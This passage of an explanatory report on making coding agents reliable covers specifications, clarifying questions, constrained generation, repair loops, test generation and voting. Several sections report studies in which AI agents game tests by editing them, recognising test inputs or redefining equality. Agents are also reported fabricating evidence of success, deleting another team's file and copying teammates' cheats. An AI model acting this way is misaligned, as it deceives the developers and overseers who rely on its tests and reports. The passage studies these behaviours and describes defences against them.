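Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this habit in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the task description. In one version, they changed a single expected answer, for example from 4 to 5. In the other, they kept the original test and added a contradictory one, so the same call had to return both 4 and 5. They told the models to follow the description and not to change the tests, so any model that passed must have cheated.

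On altered SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions where one expected answer had been changed to conflict with the task description, and 54% of the versions where the tests required two different answers to the same question. The 54% is stronger evidence of cheating, because a programmer might reasonably trust a test over a description, but contradictory tests can only be passed by cheating. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input, counted how many times the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

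The rate of cheating depended heavily on the setting. On short, self-contained problems with one changed answer, GPT-5 cheated 2.9% of the time. On the contradictory versions of those problems, it cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded instruction and 1% of the time with a strict one.

Newer models from some companies cheat much less. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. For example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та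 Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
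| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the first two models is probably too small to be meaningful, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is very large. These rates are not comparable with those from *ImpossibleBench*, whose tasks had no honest solution. They also don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday coding. *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them.

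Cheating also becomes more common when an agent is failing. In the runs that Zhao, Li and colleagues examined, agents made up evidence of success in 26% of failed attempts, and 84% of that fabrication began at or after the point where the agent could no longer recover. An agent's report of success is therefore least reliable on the tasks that are hardest for it.

Agents that work in teams can learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat did not undo its influence, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it. A system that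 shows agents each other's attempts should probably leave out the rejected ones.

### Harder work for better models

Users give better models harder jobs, which can hide the improvement from anyone who tracks only the failure rate. In Ord's original model, the chance of success depends only on the ratio of task length to half-life. An agent with a 10-hour half-life fails 6.7% of one-hour tasks. Once the half-life reaches 20 hours, it fails 3.4% of them, but if its users have moved on to two-hour tasks, it still fails 6.7%.

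Users in this example are better off because they get twice as much work for each failure. But each error now sits inside a larger change, where a reviewer will have more trouble finding it. There is little direct evidence that this happens, although OpenAI has warned that its researchers may be giving agents different tasks than before. A builder can separate the effect of better models from the effect of different tasks by running every new model on a fixed set of old tasks.

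### Whether errors are a passing phase

The rapid improvement of models is a strong argument that errors on a fixed task will soon stop mattering. With a constant failure rate ($k = 1$) and a 40-hour half-life, an agent fails 1.7% of one-hour tasks. A year of progress at the current pace multiplies the half-life by about ten, which cuts failures to 0.17%. If $k$ is 0.6, the same progress cuts failures from 7.3% to 1.9%, about a factor of four.

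The causes of failure that Zhao, Li and colleagues identified also look fixable. A lack of knowledge or skill caused 32.8% of the decisive errors. Another 57.9% came from misusing information that the agent had or could have checked, such as ignoring a stated requirement or acting on an untested assumption. Better models should make fewer mistakes of both kinds. But the benchmark's tasks came with written instructions and tests, so it largely left out errors that arise because nobody has said what the program should do.

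Models can already produce code with no known errors when the specification is complete and a machine can check the code against it. For example, a sorting function must return the same items it was given, in order, and a machine-checked proof can establish this for every possible list. When someone translates an old program into a new language, the old program can supply the correct outputs. If a model succeeds half the time and the check is exact, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 1 in 1,024, so errors use up computing time but don't reach the user. The specification still has to be right, because one that required only ordered output would accept a function that always returned an empty list.

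Much of what people want from software has no such specification. The rule "No customer can see another customer's order" applies to every page the shop has now or will add later. "Easy to use" has no test. Other requirements, such as human approval for large refunds, may become clear only once the program is running.

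## Stating the task and constraining the output

The generation error rate depends partly on the information the model has about what the user wants and partly on what the rest of the system allows it to write. A builder can change both without modifying the model.

### From a sentence to a specification

Suppose the shop owner types "refund the customer when an order is cancelled", and a customer who paid $25.00 for a set of three mugs cancels. If one mug has already shipped, the owner might want to refund all $25.00, or two thirds of it, or nothing until the mug comes back. Two thirds of $25.00 is $16.666..., so the program has to round. If it refunds $8.33 per mug and the customer cancels the mugs one by one, the customer loses a cent. If it rounds up to $8.34, the shop pays out $25.02. The instruction also doesn't specify who may cancel the order, or what should happen if the customer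 presses the button twice because the page is slow.

The owner can settle much of this with examples:

| What happens | Refund |
|---|---|
| The customer cancels before anything ships | $25.00 |
| The customer cancels after one mug has shipped | $16.67 |
| That same cancellation arrives twice | $16.67, once |
| The customer cancels the mugs one at a time | $8.33, then $8.34, then $8.33 |
| A different customer tries to cancel the order | Nothing |

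The amount for each single mug is the total owed so far, rounded to the nearest cent, minus what the customer has already received.

Examples cover only the cases that somebody thought of. The specification therefore also needs limits, such as "refunds above $200 wait for the owner's approval", and conditions that hold for every order:

- Refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid.
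- Each cancellation leads to at most one refund.
- Once the customer has cancelled every item and all refunds have gone through, they add up to exactly the amount paid.
- Only the customer who placed the order, or a member of staff, can cancel it.

The wording needs care because the first and last mugs both bring a refund of $8.33. A program that detects duplicates by amount would not refund the last one. It has to number the cancellations and compare those numbers.

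*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a range of specifications, of which examples take the least work to write. A condition such as `refunded_total <= amount_paid` takes a little more thought, and the program can check it on every refund. Logical statements that a prover can check for every possible input take the most work. Lahiri argues that the bottleneck is checking that the specification is right, because only the user knows what she meant.

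One way to test the conditions is to take an example, replace the right answer with a wrong one and see whether they reject it. If the $16.67 becomes $0, the condition that refunds never exceed the payment still holds, so on its own it would accept a program that never refunds anyone. If the $16.67 becomes $20.00 instead, all four conditions still hold, so the owner has to add the rounding rule as a fifth. Experts also miss such gaps. Lahiri shows a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had rated strong even though a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

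### When to ask

Few users would write those five conditions unprompted, but many could answer questions about them. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose asking a question only if two plausible answers would make the program behave differently. Their software lists candidate questions and drops any that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes two plausible answers, generates three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if, on some input, most of the programs for one answer agree on an output and most of those for the other agree on a different output. Requiring a majority stops a single buggy program from making a question look important.

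Even when a question passes this test, the system should ask it only if the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the damage it would do, outweighs the interruption to the user. A wrong guess about rounding costs a cent, so the system can pick a rule and mention it afterwards. A wrong guess about shipped mugs gives away stock on every such order, so it should ask. The system should look up anything the project already answers, such as whether the shop stores prices in cents.

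Agents ask far too few questions unless they are told to ask. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened the problem reports in SWE-bench Verified and had another model answer the agents' questions using the originals. Without explicit instructions to interact, the agents almost never asked anything. When the instructions described questions as critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished complete reports from incomplete ones 89% of the time, while Qwen 3 Coder still never asked. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the newer GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the questions that the benchmark's writers considered necessary. Fang and colleagues' procedure raised that share to 37%, and about half of the questions asked with it were necessary.

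Yet the share of correct programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%, which could be chance. Asking made a much bigger difference in *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which based 100 tasks on jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client and then builds the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks when it could not ask, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% after asking.

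The two studies compare different things. GPT-5.5 could already ask questions in the 62.5% condition, and its tasks were short puzzles with few missing details, which a model can often guess. The Upwork requests leave out far more, probably including details such as the input format. A model that guesses those wrong fails the automatic tests even if a human client would not have minded, so the 43-point gain probably overstates the benefit. The simulated client can also answer every question, whereas the shop owner may never have thought about rounding.

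Asking questions at the start does not uncover every requirement. About 69% of the requirements that real Upwork clients added after their first message came in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. Agents also gave wrong answers about some requirements that the client had fully explained, between 3% and 6% of them depending on the model. Luna failed a quarter of the tasks even with complete requirements, so a good specification still leaves many errors for later checks to catch.

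Which questions an agent asks also matters. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) found that removing details from problem reports cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Removing error messages seemed to hurt most, although the estimates overlap. Users can usually report what they saw, such as the web address in an error message, but not "the internal state of the cache manager". The researchers trained a small model to ask questions that were both useful and answerable. Its questions helped as much as GPT-5's, and it asked an average of 3.0 per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

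Agents could have found some of the missing information themselves. In *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026), agents identified the purpose and scope of a task most reliably, but Codex identified only about 42% of the relevant points about how the code was organised and what the data meant.

A system can also list its guesses after writing the code. Fang and colleagues built an add-on for Claude Code in which a second model compares the request with the changes and reports the decisions the request left open. In 40 small tasks, 116 of the 262 decisions it reported were missing from the agent's own account. In one demonstration, the add-on added $0.23 and about a minute and a half to a coding job that cost $0.47. The researchers have not yet measured whether developers act on these lists.

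### Showing users a test to approve

A question in prose can be as ambiguous as the request, so TiCoder, the system in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), shows the user a concrete test instead. It generates several programs and several tests, runs every test on every program, and picks the test that divides the programs most evenly. The user marks the test right or wrong, and TiCoder discards the programs that don't match the answer. If six programs split three against three, either answer removes half of them. The shop owner could judge a test like this one without reading any code: "One of three mugs has shipped and the customer cancels. Refund $16.67?"

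In their user study, 15 programmers each did three short Python tasks, trying to find the correct program among five suggestions. They succeeded 40% of the time when they saw only the programs and 84% when they first approved or rejected two tests. When they had to write the tests' expected results themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than 40%. Participants also reported less mental effort with the tests and took no longer. The set-up favoured the method, because the researchers made sure the tests would catch some of the wrong programs.

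One task asked for the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, and everyone who saw 0 proposed as the answer approved it. But half of the participants who had to supply the answer wrote 3. If the system had proposed 3, some participants would probably have approved it, and TiCoder would then have discarded every correct program. Users therefore need a way to skip a test they are unsure about.

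In tests with a simulated user who never makes mistakes, TiCoder raised the share of correct first suggestions by about 46 percentage points within five questions, averaged over four older models and two benchmarks. TiCoder seems to need few questions. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier paper on the method, reports that finding a test that matched the user's intent took an average of 1.5 to 1.7 questions.

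TiCoder depends on its programs giving different results. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, cites evidence that models tend to settle on one reading of a request and repeat it. If all six programs refund the full $25.00, no test separates them and the owner never sees a question about the shipped mug. Mitsui therefore has the model first name each point the request leaves open, then write two throwaway programs that differ only on that point. The system looks for an input on which their results differ. The user picks the right result, and the system keeps it as a permanent test.

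Mitsui planted one open point in each of 40 tasks. The method found an input that separates the two readings for 92.5% of the tasks, and it captured the intended decision for 85% with one model and 90% with another. Ordinary generated tests are a poor substitute, since 42.7% of 600 test suites had no test that could tell the two readings apart. But Mitsui tried the method without real users, who could face a long list of choices. When a model looked for open points in a request, it typically named seven, and only 17% of these concerned the planted one. A filter such as the one in CONTRA would help.

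### Standing instruction files

Developers can put instructions in a file called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` so that they do not have to repeat them in every session. According to *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), more than 60,000 public GitHub projects have such a file. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes a minimal one with 21 lines about the project's commands, code style and folders.

There is little evidence so far that these files make code more correct. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* tested several agents on SWE-bench and on a new benchmark of projects that use the files, and found no significant gain in tasks solved. The agents did follow the instructions, so they tested and explored more. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested two agents on three Python projects and also found no gain, with enough data to rule out a gain larger than 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying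 the instructions did reduce needless runs of the full test suite.

Most of the files in the second study were general style guides and architectural notes. An agent can infer much of that from the code, but not, for example, that gift cards are never refundable. The gains from Wu and colleagues' one-sentence request for secure code also suggest that an instruction helps most when it covers something the model would otherwise neglect. A file of facts an agent can't infer might do better than a style guide, but neither study tested one.

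Models also receive a great deal of text besides project files. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, recorded the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. In one Claude Code release, the user's sentence made up 0.03% of the request, and nearly all the rest was the vendor's instructions and tool descriptions. Vendors change this text between releases, mostly without users seeing the changes, and a project file may contradict it.

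Rules with unclear scope also cause errors. Whenever a model broke a written rule in Mitsui's tests, it had decided for itself how far the rule extended. "Round refunds to the nearest cent" is unclear because it could apply to each mug or to the total. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends measuring the effect of instruction files and maintaining them like configuration. A builder can measure the effect by running the same set of tasks with and without the file whenever the file or the agent changes.

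### Constrained generation

Constrained generation rules out some mistakes that instructions only make less likely. Each time the software picks a token, a checker tests whether the program so far, including that token, could still be completed as a valid program. If not, the software sets the token's probability to zero and picks again. An ordinary compiler cannot do this check because it rejects unfinished programs.

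Earlier checkers enforced only grammar. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, added type rules for TypeScript, a widely used language for web software. A type is a kind of value, such as a number or a piece of text. In their example, the program has reached `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` accepts only text:

| Possible continuation | Grammar | Types | Reason |
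|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Reject | Reject | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | Accept | Reject | Nothing called `number` exists |
| `()` | Accept | Reject | A number is not a function |
| `, 10)` | Accept | Reject | `num` is still a number |
| `.toString()` | Accept | Accept | It turns the number into text |

The checker finds the last option by searching the operations available on a number for a chain that ends in text.

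Across six open models, type constraints cut the number of programs that failed to compile by about three quarters on one benchmark and by more than half on another. Perfect enforcement of grammar alone would have removed only about 9% and 5% of these failures. Generation with type constraints took 39% and 52% longer. The share of programs that passed their tests rose only slightly, for example from 79.6% to 81.8% for Qwen2.5 32B, because most of the wrong programs already compiled without the constraints.

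Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, reran the method and found that it usually made results worse. Qwen2.5 32B passed 82.3% of tasks without constraints and 72.3% with them. The checker covers only part of TypeScript, so it blocks some valid programs. One program needed to call `isPalindrome`, a function that the model would have defined further down. TypeScript allows this call but the checker does not, so after `is` the model had to continue to `isNaN`, an existing function with a different purpose. The program compiled but was wrong. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

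These findings are compatible. Mündler and colleagues imitated a checker that covered the whole language by keeping every program that compiled without constraints and regenerating only the others. A builder with an incomplete checker should do the same. Biagiola and colleagues found that constraints did help with TOML, a configuration format simple enough for a checker to cover completely. The gain ranged from 2.5% for a large model to 54% for a very small one.

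All these models are from 2024 or earlier. Current agents usually compile their code and repair it, so they have less to gain from constrained generation. Vendors of commercial models rarely give users the full list of token probabilities, so usually only the vendor can constrain generation.

The method cannot detect a wrong amount, because a refund of $25.00 has the same type as a refund of $16.67. It also cannot detect a second refund for the same cancellation or a missing check on who is cancelling.

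### Restricting the language, the components and the size of a change

A builder can also rule out some errors, or expose them sooner, by choosing what the model works with.

| Choice | What it prevents | Cost | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed language | Values of the wrong kind, calls to missing functions | More failed builds | Agents bypass the type checker, for example with `any` in TypeScript |
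| Memory-safe language | Reading or writing outside the memory reserved for a value | Rewriting old code, sometimes slower programs | Sections marked `unsafe` in Rust multiply |
| Approved components | Mistakes that the component already guards against | Someone has to maintain them, and one flaw affects every user | Agents write their own versions |
| Approved package list | Invented packages and most malicious ones | A delay for each new package | Requests for exceptions pile up |
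| Smaller changes | Errors that later work builds on | Someone has to divide the work, and there are more reviews | Pieces work alone but fail together |

Strict languages turn some hidden errors into visible ones, which is worthwhile if the agent can repair them. But there can be many errors to repair. Mündler and colleagues cite tests on difficult Rust tasks in which 18% of programs by OpenAI's o1-mini and 39% by DeepSeek R1 failed to compile. For OCaml and Haskell, which are rare in training data, 40% to 60% failed. Those models are nearly two years old, so current rates are probably much lower. Types alone also do little for security. The models that Veracode tested wrote secure code less often in Java, which enforces types before the code runs, than in Python, which does not.

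Approved components can prevent errors that language rules miss. The Python library for verifying signatures, for example, makes the programmer name the method. Similarly, the shop's builder could write one refund function that enforces the five conditions and give the agent no other way to reach the payment service. Every later feature would then apply the same conditions, including any mistakes in them.

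Smaller changes help mainly because they allow more checks. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a ten-hour job and fails at a constant rate, it has a 93.3% chance on each of ten one-hour pieces, but still a 50% chance of getting all ten right. If a check catches 80% of failures and the agent gets one fresh attempt after each catch, checking only at the end raises the chance of a correct result to 70%, while checking after every piece raises it to 84%. This assumes that the checks work equally well on pieces and on the whole, which is not always true. If one piece stores refunds in cents and another reads them as dollars, each can pass its own tests, but a customer owed $16.67 receives $1,667.

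## Testing, repairing and choosing between attempts

Running the finished program on one of the shop owner's examples would expose that mix-up, because the refund would come out as $1,667 instead of $16.67. A coding agent can act on such a failure immediately, editing and retesting until everything passes or the budget runs out.

A test-and-repair loop can help in two ways. Error messages show the model what went wrong, and each retry is another chance to get the code right, since the model's output varies randomly. A model that gets a task right 70% of the time has a 91% chance of getting it right at least once in two independent attempts, even without error messages. To measure what the error messages contribute, a study has to compare repair with the same number of fresh attempts.

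### Repair compared with a fresh attempt

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing failed programs with generating new ones, using Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Python puzzles. When a program failed its tests, the model explained the fault and wrote a new version. On the harder puzzles, ten first attempts by GPT-4 with one repair each had a pass rate about 5% higher than 20 fresh attempts. Two first attempts with ten repairs each did about 3% worse than 22 fresh ones, so varied first attempts mattered more than repeated repairs of any one of them. The quality of the model's explanations limited its repairs. When human programmers explained the faults instead, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

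Those models are obsolete, but small current ones can show the same weakness. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small open models up to eight retries on 378 short Python tasks. The smallest model solved 74.9% of the tasks when each retry simply repeated the request, and 68.8% when the model also saw its failed program. Showing the real error message helped no more than saying only that the program was wrong. Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model that sees its old program tends to make a small edit to it. When models saw their old program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. The loss shrank as the models got better, and the two methods tied for the largest one. The smallest model still solved 12 percentage points more tasks with repair than with a single attempt, so comparing only those two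 would have hidden the loss.

Feedback did help in a study of code that controls simulated robots. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) gave a small model five retries to fix each of 252 programs it had got wrong. It fixed 85.3% with feedback and 68.3% without. But feedback copied from other failures worked about as well as the real feedback, and so did a fixed paragraph of guidance. The model seems to have lacked general advice about the task, which the builder could have put in the first prompt.

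Larger agents may gain little from running code when they fix bugs in well-known projects. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 the same 200 SWE-bench tasks twice, once letting them run tests freely and once telling them not to run any. The agents succeeded in 21 cases only when they could run tests and in 16 only when they couldn't, so running tests brought a net gain of 1.25 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens when told not to run tests.

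One reason is that the agents' own tests were too easy to pass. Among the tasks that an agent failed both ways and on which it had run its own tests, at least one of those runs had passed in 81% of Claude Code's cases and all of Codex's. The agents saw a success message and stopped, but their fixes then failed the official tests.

The result does not justify turning tests off. With 100 tasks in each comparison, a real difference of several points could go unnoticed, and Claude Code did four points worse on one set when the researchers blocked test commands. The tasks are also public bug reports, often with good descriptions and small fixes. Rahman and colleagues found that failing tests and error messages helped agents recover from their first mistake in most software tasks. An agent that cannot run code may reason more carefully before it edits, which would reconcile the two findings, but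 neither study tested this.

Asking for more tests doesn't help much either. When Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) told four models to write more or fewer test files than usual, the number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500 (*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*). Most of the test files contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one. The agents were using these files to see what the program was doing, which is useful but doesn't show whether the result is right.

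### Where the tests come from

An existing project usually has tests that check whether existing features still work. The owner's examples can also serve as tests, and they reflect what she wants. The rest of a new feature needs new tests, and the model that wrote the code often writes those too.

If the model has decided that a cancelled order always brings a full refund, even if one mug has shipped, it will probably write a test that expects $25.00, and the test will pass. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect. They had five models write programs for set exercises, kept faulty ones that were hard to expose, and asked the same models for tests. Tests written in the conversation that contained the faulty program exposed about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation with only the task description.

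When a model was given the code, adding the task description raised detection by only 1.9 points on average, so the model was mostly describing what the code did. Asking it to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not make up the loss. Coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, was above 90% in nearly every set-up, so it did not indicate which tests would detect a wrong result.

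Builders should have the model write tests in a fresh conversation, which takes almost no effort to start. This stops the model from copying mistakes from the code into the tests, but the model can still misread the same ten-word request in the same way. Even the better method missed three quarters of these faults.

Tests can also reject correct code. *REAgent* (2026) reports that only 13% of the tests a model wrote directly from bug reports were correct, meaning they reproduced the bug and passed once the human fix was in place. A more guided method raised that to between 23% and 46%.

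Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured both kinds of mistake for newer models. They collected 82,579 attempted fixes for 619 real tasks, used the official tests to sort them into right and wrong, and ran the models' tests on all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong fixes but accepted only 50.2% of the right ones. In one task, a web server failed to start when its settings listed several addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test correctly failed on the old code and passed with the human fix, but it rejected another correct fix because it also required an error message for an empty list, which was not part of the task.

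### What a passed test is worth

The value of a check depends on how good the code was beforehand. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are right, $t$ the rate at which the check accepts right code and $f$ the rate at which it accepts wrong code. (In the earlier formula for benchmark scores, $f$ stood for false alarms.) The share of accepted outputs that are right is

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose a fraction $p = 0.7$ of attempts are right, and the check passes right attempts with probability $t = 0.95$ and wrong ones with probability $f = 0.2$. Of 1,000 attempts, 700 are right and 665 of those pass, while 300 are wrong and 60 of those pass. So 665 of the 725 accepted outputs, or 92%, are right. Halving $f$ to 0.1 raises that share to 96%, but raising $t$ to 1 instead leaves it at about 92%. Errors get through when the check accepts wrong code, whereas rejecting right code mainly costs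 money.

Retrying until a program passes would leave the 92% unchanged if every task were equally hard, but real tasks vary in difficulty. If the model misreads a particular request every time, each wrong program has a 20% chance of passing the check. The chance that at least one has passed is 49% after three attempts and 89% after ten. Limiting retries therefore keeps some errors from users and saves money.

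Lu and colleagues measured $t$ and $f$ for tests that models write. The last column assumes that 70% of the fixes are correct before testing.

| Tests written by | Right fixes accepted ($t$) | Wrong fixes accepted ($f$) | Share of accepted fixes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | up to 11% | at least 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | up to 14% | at least 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | up to 26% | at least 87% |

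Filtering at the rates in the first two rows leaves code about as pure as in the worked example, but discards between a third and a half of the good code. These tasks were unusually hard to write tests for, so ordinary ones should give better figures. But the fixes came from many different models. When an agent tests its own code, its tests repeat its misreadings of the task, which would raise $f$.

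### Testing rules instead of examples

Property-based testing is one way to lower $f$. A programmer, or a model, writes a rule that must hold for every input, and a tool generates hundreds of inputs to find one that breaks it. For the shop, one rule is that once a customer has cancelled every item, the refunds add up to exactly the amount paid. The tool would try orders of many prices and sizes, and an order of three items for $25.00 would soon expose a program that rounds each refund up to $8.34. Nobody has to work out the right refund for each order, because the tool checks the total refunded against the amount paid.

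Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that reads a Python module, infers such rules from its code and documentation, and tests them with a tool called Hypothesis. When a test fails, the agent checks whether its rule was wrong before reporting a bug. On 100 popular packages it produced 984 reports. The researchers reviewed 50 and judged 56% to be real bugs, rising to 86% among the 21 that scored highest on a ranking scale. According to *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), the 50 came from the 80% of reports that a model had ranked highest, so the share of real bugs among all 984 was probably lower. Developers merged three of the patches the researchers submitted.

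Finding bugs in mature packages is a hard test, and the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. *PBT-Bench* (2026) instead plants bugs in 40 Python libraries. Each bug breaks a rule in the library's documentation but is missed by the library's own tests. The best agent found 83% of them. Telling agents to use property-based testing changed the result by between -8 and +42 points, depending on the model. No single model was best on the hardest bugs, and all sixteen combinations of model and instructions together reliably found 99.5%.

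The method still depends on how much the rules say and on which kinds of input the tool generates.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing shows which faults a set of tests would miss. A tool makes a small change to working code, such as deleting the line that checks for duplicate cancellations, and runs the tests. If they all still pass, they do not detect that fault. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that the tests detect.

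A model can use the faults that its tests miss to decide which tests to write next. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a system that feeds these faults back to the model in rounds. Its tests detected about 89% of the faults planted in two sets of Java exercises, more than tests from either a conventional test generator or a model without this feedback.

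Meta described its own version in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) and has since deployed it in the system that checks its programmers' changes. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) distinguishes hardening tests, which pass on the current code and guard against later mistakes, from catching tests, which find bugs in the change a programmer has just proposed. Catching tests are harder to produce and more valuable.

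Meta's generator was built for hardening, so it discarded any test that failed on the new code. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) points out that some of those tests had passed on the version before the change. Such a test shows that the change altered the program's behaviour, but someone still has to decide whether the programmer intended that, because a deliberate new refund rule would make the old test fail just as a bug would.

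Hardening tests must pass on the current code, so they can enforce bugs in code a model wrote. If the code refunds $25.00 where it should refund $16.67, a hardening test for that refund will require $25.00. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes models mistaking a bug for the intended behaviour and writing a test that requires it. Mutation also only alters lines that exist, so the score can be perfect even if the program is missing a rule for gift cards.

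### Keeping the agent from gaming the tests

Some agents pass tests by editing them or by writing code that recognises them, which raises $f$ for the tasks the agent cannot solve. Zhong and colleagues tried several defences on their impossible tasks. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but the models then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped Claude Opus 4.1 from rewriting them, its most common method of cheating. It did not stop agents from writing code that looks for a test's input and returns the expected answer.

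Zhong and colleagues also let agents request human help if they found a fault in the task. A request ended the run. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Averaged over all the models, repeated submissions raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38% and the share of ordinary tasks solved from 80% to 83%.

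The agent should be able to read some tests while it works, with others kept for the final check. A different model, or at least the same model in a fresh conversation, should write the final tests from the request alone. The system should restore the original test files before the last run, in case the agent has changed them. It should also hide the final tests' error messages from the agent, since an agent that sees them after every attempt will soon know what the tests contain. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating on tests, found that even hidden tests miss some cheating.

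### Choosing between several attempts

A system can generate several programs and pick one instead of repairing a single program. Generating them is easy, but most of the possible gain depends on which one the system picks. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a system built on open models, made eight attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Best single run | 343 |
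| Eight runs, each judged only by its own tests | 346 |
| Eight runs, judged by one another's tests | 376 |
| Eight runs, with a perfect choice | 408 |

Judging each attempt by its own tests gained almost nothing, because a wrong program tends to come with tests that it passes. Applying one run's tests to another run's code achieved about half of the possible gain. A larger and more varied pool of attempts increases the possible gain further. In *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026), the best single system fixed 396 of the same 500 bugs, and all the systems together fixed 443. A method that can combine parts of several patches fixed 426.

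Extra attempts stop helping fairly soon, even with a reliable score for each one. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using 100 agents on long tasks such as writing fast code for graphics chips. Ten teams of ten cooperating agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks.

Where no tests exist, a system can choose between attempts by voting. Two correct programs may have completely different text, so the system runs all the attempts on the same inputs and groups those that give the same outputs. *Semantic Voting* (2026) takes the shortest program from the largest group. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) notes that exact matching is brittle, because two good programs may differ on one odd input, and picks the program whose outputs agree most with those of the others.

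If three attempts each have an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 78% of the time. Disagreement between attempts is also a useful warning sign. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), programs by four models behaved identically on 147 of 164 short problems, and the programs were right on 95.2% of those. On the 17 problems where the models split, the chosen program was right only 52.9% of the time. Voting was right on 90.9% of all the problems, slightly below the best single model's 93.3%. Seven of its 15 errors were on problems where all four models agreed, so a system that accepted every unanimous answer would have missed nearly half of the errors.

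### Mistakes that attempts share

The 78% figure assumes that attempts are independent, as von Neumann's majority scheme did. If a request leads the model to the wrong reading 60% of the time, adding attempts makes the majority more likely to be wrong, from 65% of the time with three attempts to 75% with eleven.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how little correlated voters add. If $n$ voters have a correlation of $\gamma$ between any two of them, their vote is about as steady as that of

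$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

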